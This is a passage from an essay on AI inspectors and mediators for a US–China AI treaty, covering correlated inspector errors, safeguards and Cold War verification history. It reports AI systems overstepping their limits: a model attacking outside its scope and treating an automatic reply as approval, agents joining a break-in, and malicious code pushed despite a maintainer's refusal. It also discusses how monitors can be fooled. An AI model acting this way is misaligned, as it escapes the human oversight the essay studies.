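Now suppose half of each inspector's misses have a shared cause, such as a method of disguising logs that was absent from both inspectors' training data. Both then miss the same 5% of violations. Each also misses another 5% separately, which is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.26%, of the remaining violations. By coincidence, these separate misses overlap on 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.26% of all violations. Altogether, about 5.3% of violations get past both inspectors, more than five times as many as before, although each inspector still misses 10% on its own.

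The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of overlap and adds a third inspector that misses 10% and shares the same cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two inspectors both miss | Three inspectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Nine tenths | 9.0% | 9.0% |

A third inspector removes nine tenths of the remaining failures if the inspectors' misses are independent, but almost none if half of the misses have a common cause.

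Different language models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more often if they came from the same developer, had the same basic design or were about the same size. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)*, all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 test problems. On one of those problems, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

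Models from the same developer are likely to have similar training data, and so similar blind spots. The developer may also have taught them the same habits, such as putting too much weight on finishing the task, and anyone who planted a backdoor in one could have planted it in the others. Models from different companies can share some of these problems if their training data overlaps. Copies of one model are worse still, because they share any bad aims as well as blind spots. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents joined in instead of stopping one another.

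Less capable inspectors may have an advantage, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more errors in common. If two weaker inspectors each missed 20% of violations independently, only 4% of violations would get past both, compared with 5.3% for the two more accurate inspectors with the shared cause. The studies used exam questions and job applications, so nobody knows how much inspectors' errors would overlap when they check training records. Governments could measure this by giving both inspectors the same set of known violations and counting how many both missed.

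### What each safeguard rules out

Narrow permissions give the most reliable protection, but only against some harms. An inspector with no network connection can't attack anyone over the internet, whatever its aims. An instruction to stay offline is much weaker. In ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had often misbehaved, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but disconnecting the network would have prevented all of them. Permissions can't prevent a false "pass", a flattering summary or a biased proposal, because the inspector or mediator has to be able to write something.

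Outputs that people can check independently deal with part of this. If an inspector has to cite the log entry behind every "fail", the accused state can examine the entry, and the inspector can't invent a violation without someone noticing. A false "pass" is harder to catch because there is no entry to examine. To test for false passes, the parties could mix known violations into the real material. If the inspector caught all of 60 planted violations, the parties could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those. The test would not cover a disguise nobody had thought to plant, or a system that recognised the test cases and took more care with them, though a less capable inspector should be worse at recognising them. For a mediator's summary, each delegation could check that its own offers appear in the version the other side receives. That check would have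 caught the missing Chinese offer, whichever of the four failures caused it, provided the Chinese delegation read that version.

Human decisions can stop a system's mistake or misconduct from turning into action. In the most serious case from July 2026, a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it despite pressure, according to AISI's account in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The maintainer could read the code, but an official who sees only an AI system's summary has much less to go on, and the persuasion study suggests that the official's sense of whether the system is honest would be of little help. A person also has to be there to answer when a system asks for approval. In the ten scenarios that Souly and colleagues examined most closely, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82%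 of runs and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval.

Human officials therefore protect a treaty best when they have other evidence and enough time to use it. No government should accuse its rival, or end an inspection, on an AI verdict alone. Requiring a human decision wouldn't prevent a violation that the inspector never reported, since the official would have nothing to decide.

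Using AI inspectors from different developers makes it less likely that one company's bias or bad training determines the result. An American and a Chinese model would probably have different national biases, so a disagreement between them could show people where to look. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both models may have learned from much of the same text. A power classifier isn't trained on that text, so it is a better second check than another language model.

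## Why better tools may not produce an agreement

The case for AI inspectors and mediators assumes that rival states would limit dangerous AI if they could check on each other. History gives some reason to doubt this, because states have long been able to open their factories and bases to inspectors but have rarely agreed to do so. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and some of those rely on little more than each side's own reports.

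### How much inspection can both sides accept?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is so uncommon, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors then learn more than whether the state is complying, so a deal must allow enough access to assure the state that is checking without making the inspected state easier to defeat. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

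If American inspectors learned where China's computing was most vulnerable, Washington might gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. It can't credibly promise to ignore what it has learned, so Beijing has a reason to keep the inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, two states can always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military value, no matter how tempting cheating is.

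The trade-off can leave no room for a deal. Suppose we measure access by the share of China's cheating that the access would let the United States catch. In the earlier model of two rival states, if the United States thinks China will comply with probability *q*, it has to be able to catch more than 1/(1 + 2*q*) of any cheating before complying is better for the United States than cheating. The limits on what China would allow are invented.

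| Situation | Share the United States needs to catch | Most that China would allow | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centre, United States 50% sure of China | 50% | 65% | 50% to 65% |
| Same data centre, United States 25% sure of China | 67% | 65% | None |
| China's army also uses the data centre, United States 50% sure | 50% | 40% | None |
| Same as above, but an AI inspector reveals only a verdict | 50% | 60% | 50% to 60% |

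The range disappears if the United States trusts China less or if the building contains more secrets. In the last row, a better tool restores the range because each check reveals less, so China can allow more of them.

In Iraq, there seems to have been no inspection arrangement that both sides would have accepted. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still resisted the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but visits to them would also have shown his enemies how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. An AI inspector that could report only whether Iraq was hiding weapons work might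 have helped, provided Saddam believed that the CIA didn't control it.

A tool of this kind did help with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the Soviet Union's banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as its permitted SS-25. The United States devised a sensor for one factory to show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of other missiles. The sensor allowed the two sides to drop an earlier American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials had decided they couldn't accept at their own sites.

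Soviet leaders' views had changed as well as the sensor. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders had concluded that their armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A better sensor might not have been enough if the leaders had still believed that inspections would weaken the Soviet Union militarily.

### When better analysis makes states more secretive

Daley argues that progress in monitoring can make agreement harder. He imagines a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. Each state gets warning of what the other is building, but neither has to stop. His argument runs as follows, with China as the inspected state:

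1. China supplies narrow records, such as regular statements of how much its chips have been used.
2. Better AI analysis helps the United States find undeclared training runs. It also reveals more from harmless records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable China's computing supply is.
3. China has to consider what future AI systems might learn from records that the United States has stored. It plans for the worst and supplies less.
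4. With fewer records, the United States is less sure that China is complying, so it asks for more access.
5. Opponents of the deal in Washington use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive checks, which makes China more fearful, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

On the scale above, better analysis might let the United States catch 60% of cheating with the same records that used to let it catch 50%. But if China responds by withholding half the records, the United States might catch only 40%, and both sides would lose a deal they could have reached without the better analysis.

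Daley supports this argument with arms control history, but nobody has measured the effect for AI. The missile sensor shows that the cycle isn't inevitable, since it gave the United States more assurance while revealing less. The result depends on whether a new tool improves detection more than it increases what else a rival can learn.

His main remedy is filterability, which means separating a compliance claim from other secrets. In practice, a technical body would state what each monitoring method could reveal beyond the claim. It would test how much leaks when someone repeats a question many times or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could keep the records.

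An AI inspector that deletes what it reads would help with this by leaving fewer stored records for a future system to analyse. But filtering can't restrict what spy agencies infer from sources outside the agreement, and checking the filter is itself a form of monitoring. Daley expects filtering to slow the cycle rather than end it.

He also assumes that both states want warning. A state that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would lose by warning its rival, so it would have no reason to join, no matter how well the monitoring protected its secrets.

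### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments argued about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections. The United States had asked for 20, and by February it had come down to seven, according to TIME.

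*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the demand for 20 inspections a year came from a plan to sample 20% of unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such events a year. If the Soviet Union had secretly carried out five tests in a year, 20 inspections of randomly chosen events would have given inspectors a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the tests. The chance would have been 31% with seven inspections and 14% with three. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events.

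No calculation can show that 31% is adequate and 14% is not, because that depends on how much the Soviet Union would gain from a few secret tests, how much it would lose if inspectors caught it, and how much risk the American government would accept. President Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides agreed on how to conduct them. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one.

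A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had held two conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet side apparently thought he had offered two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. An AI mediator could have given both sides the same written record, which would have prevented the misunderstanding but not the underlying disagreement.

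The negotiators also had a promising new tool, automatic seismic stations known as "black boxes", which Soviet and American scientists endorsed in September 1962 as a way to monitor a ban. Kennedy's science adviser told him that the stations wouldn't remove the need for inspections, because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, but the talks remained deadlocked between three inspections and seven. That July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused all inspections. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

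Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, treats whether verification is "adequate" as a political judgement. Technical evidence limits what people can reasonably claim, but doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. For example, supporters and opponents of a nuclear test ban disagreed about the risk that a country would muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed that this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of building the cavity and the consequences of being caught.

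Some opponents of a nuclear test ban wanted to keep testing, so even perfect verification would not have answered their objections. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that the United States needed an energetic testing programme to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's answer to accounts that emphasise domestic politics is that, if inspection exposed no secrets, each state could accept whatever level of checking the other's most suspicious officials demanded. Khrushchev's memoirs support this, since he wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. But their answer doesn't cover people who would oppose a limit even if the other side obeyed it. The test ban seems to have faced both this kind of opposition and concern about exposing secrets.

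Negotiators of an AI treaty would face similar arguments about how large a secret training run the checks must detect, how soon, and with what probability. It is also unclear who would settle these arguments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the US and Chinese governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has experience testing frontier models but can't regulate them, while more powerful security agencies have less of that experience. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. If an AI inspector reported a violation, neither government would have an obvious body to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

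### Where better tools have helped

Verification technology has sometimes made an agreement possible. In an appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze that would have needed extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked too. By 1972, when the two countries signed SALT I, spy satellites could do enough of the checking without inspectors.

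Satellites also affected what the treaty covered. The two sides could use them to count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. Negotiators of an AI agreement might similarly limit chips or computation because inspectors can check them, even if their main concern is a model's abilities. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is confounded, however, because a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

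Joint technical work can help before governments agree on terms. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. New American data later suggested, wrongly, that the scientists had been too optimistic, and this contributed to years of argument.

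The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants an AI counterpart that works in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country. Engineers would test what a system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what information it leaks. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on the kinds of cheating they will test for, and to publish the uncertainty in their results, so that opponents can't reopen every technical question when a deal is close.

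This preparation could matter because political openings can be brief. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A state that was 90% sure its rival would want to cheat may become only 50% sure, which makes a closely monitored deal worth the risk even though the state still doesn't trust its rival. In the simple model, this change lowers the share of cheating that the state needs to catch from 83% to 50%. An inspector that catches 60% would then be sufficient, but only if somebody had already built it.

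Harack and colleagues argue more generally that an AI agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. The historical cases support this, though they also show governments rejecting tools that might have been good enough.

### Who else could use the tools, and who is left out

A tool that helps two governments negotiate in secret could help other groups do the same. Forethought, which outlined the AI delegates, mediators and auditors, warns that AI companies could use such tools to collude against the rest of society, or a small group could use them to plot a coup. Confidential tools are the most worrying. Plotters normally risk exposure when they approach someone who may report them. A confidential AI mediator could tell them whether enough people would join, and delete the answers if too few would.

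Forethought still favours developing some of these tools. It thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for handling advanced AI safely, and could help the rest of society resist cartels and coups. It also expects others to build the tools anyway, probably with less care. Some uses, such as running an open public discussion, offer little opportunity for abuse. Forethought does not claim to know which designs would do more good than harm.

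States keep racing partly because they expect someone else to build a dangerous technology anyway. The same expectation is a reason to build a safer version only if that version replaces the dangerous one or protects people from it. This seems easier to achieve with an auditor that answers a few fixed questions about chips than with a secret mediator that will discuss anything.

Even if Washington and Beijing used the tools responsibly, other countries might object to the result. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for mandatory safety tests and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the United Nations to consider a body to verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that neither the United States nor China signed, and warns that their private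 dialogue could set rules for everyone else. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain didn't sign either, so the countries outside the bilateral talks don't all want the same thing.

If only the two leading powers received an AI inspector's verdicts, other countries would have to take their word that the treaty was working. The treaty would need help from some of these countries, because they host chips and cloud services that a cheating state could use, and they could ask for a share in the verification system in return. That would make the system more legitimate, but each additional government with access to the results would be another possible source of leaks.

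### What a weaker system would change

A weaker AI system could be most useful in the joint testing that might precede a treaty. American and Chinese engineers could try to hide training runs from an AI inspector built on an old open model, and measure how much secret information it leaked, without either country exposing its best systems. Smaller countries could afford to run and study the same model. They wouldn't see the secret records the inspector read, but they could judge how far to trust its verdicts.

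Using a less capable AI system as an inspector could ease or worsen the trade-off between transparency and security. A government might give such an inspector more access if its own experts could study the system. But if the weaker inspector caught only 45% of cheating and the other state needed it to catch 50%, the two states would still not reach a deal.

Making the AI inspector less capable wouldn't limit what a rival could infer from its reports. The United States could analyse them with its best model, so China would have to consider that model's abilities when deciding how much to disclose.

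Arguments about whether verification is adequate might become harder to settle. Just as opponents of the nuclear test ban could point to underground cavities as a way to hide tests, opponents of an AI treaty could point to each new frontier model as another way to fool an AI inspector whose own model is frozen. Some of their warnings would be correct, and each would give governments a reason to demand more access or a stronger inspector.

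Using less capable systems would also do little to prevent misuse. The Habermas Machine relied on a model introduced in 2022 to find common ground between people, and old models are cheap and easy to copy. Restricting a system to a narrow purpose protects better, since a classifier that only reads a chip's power use can't help anyone organise a cartel.
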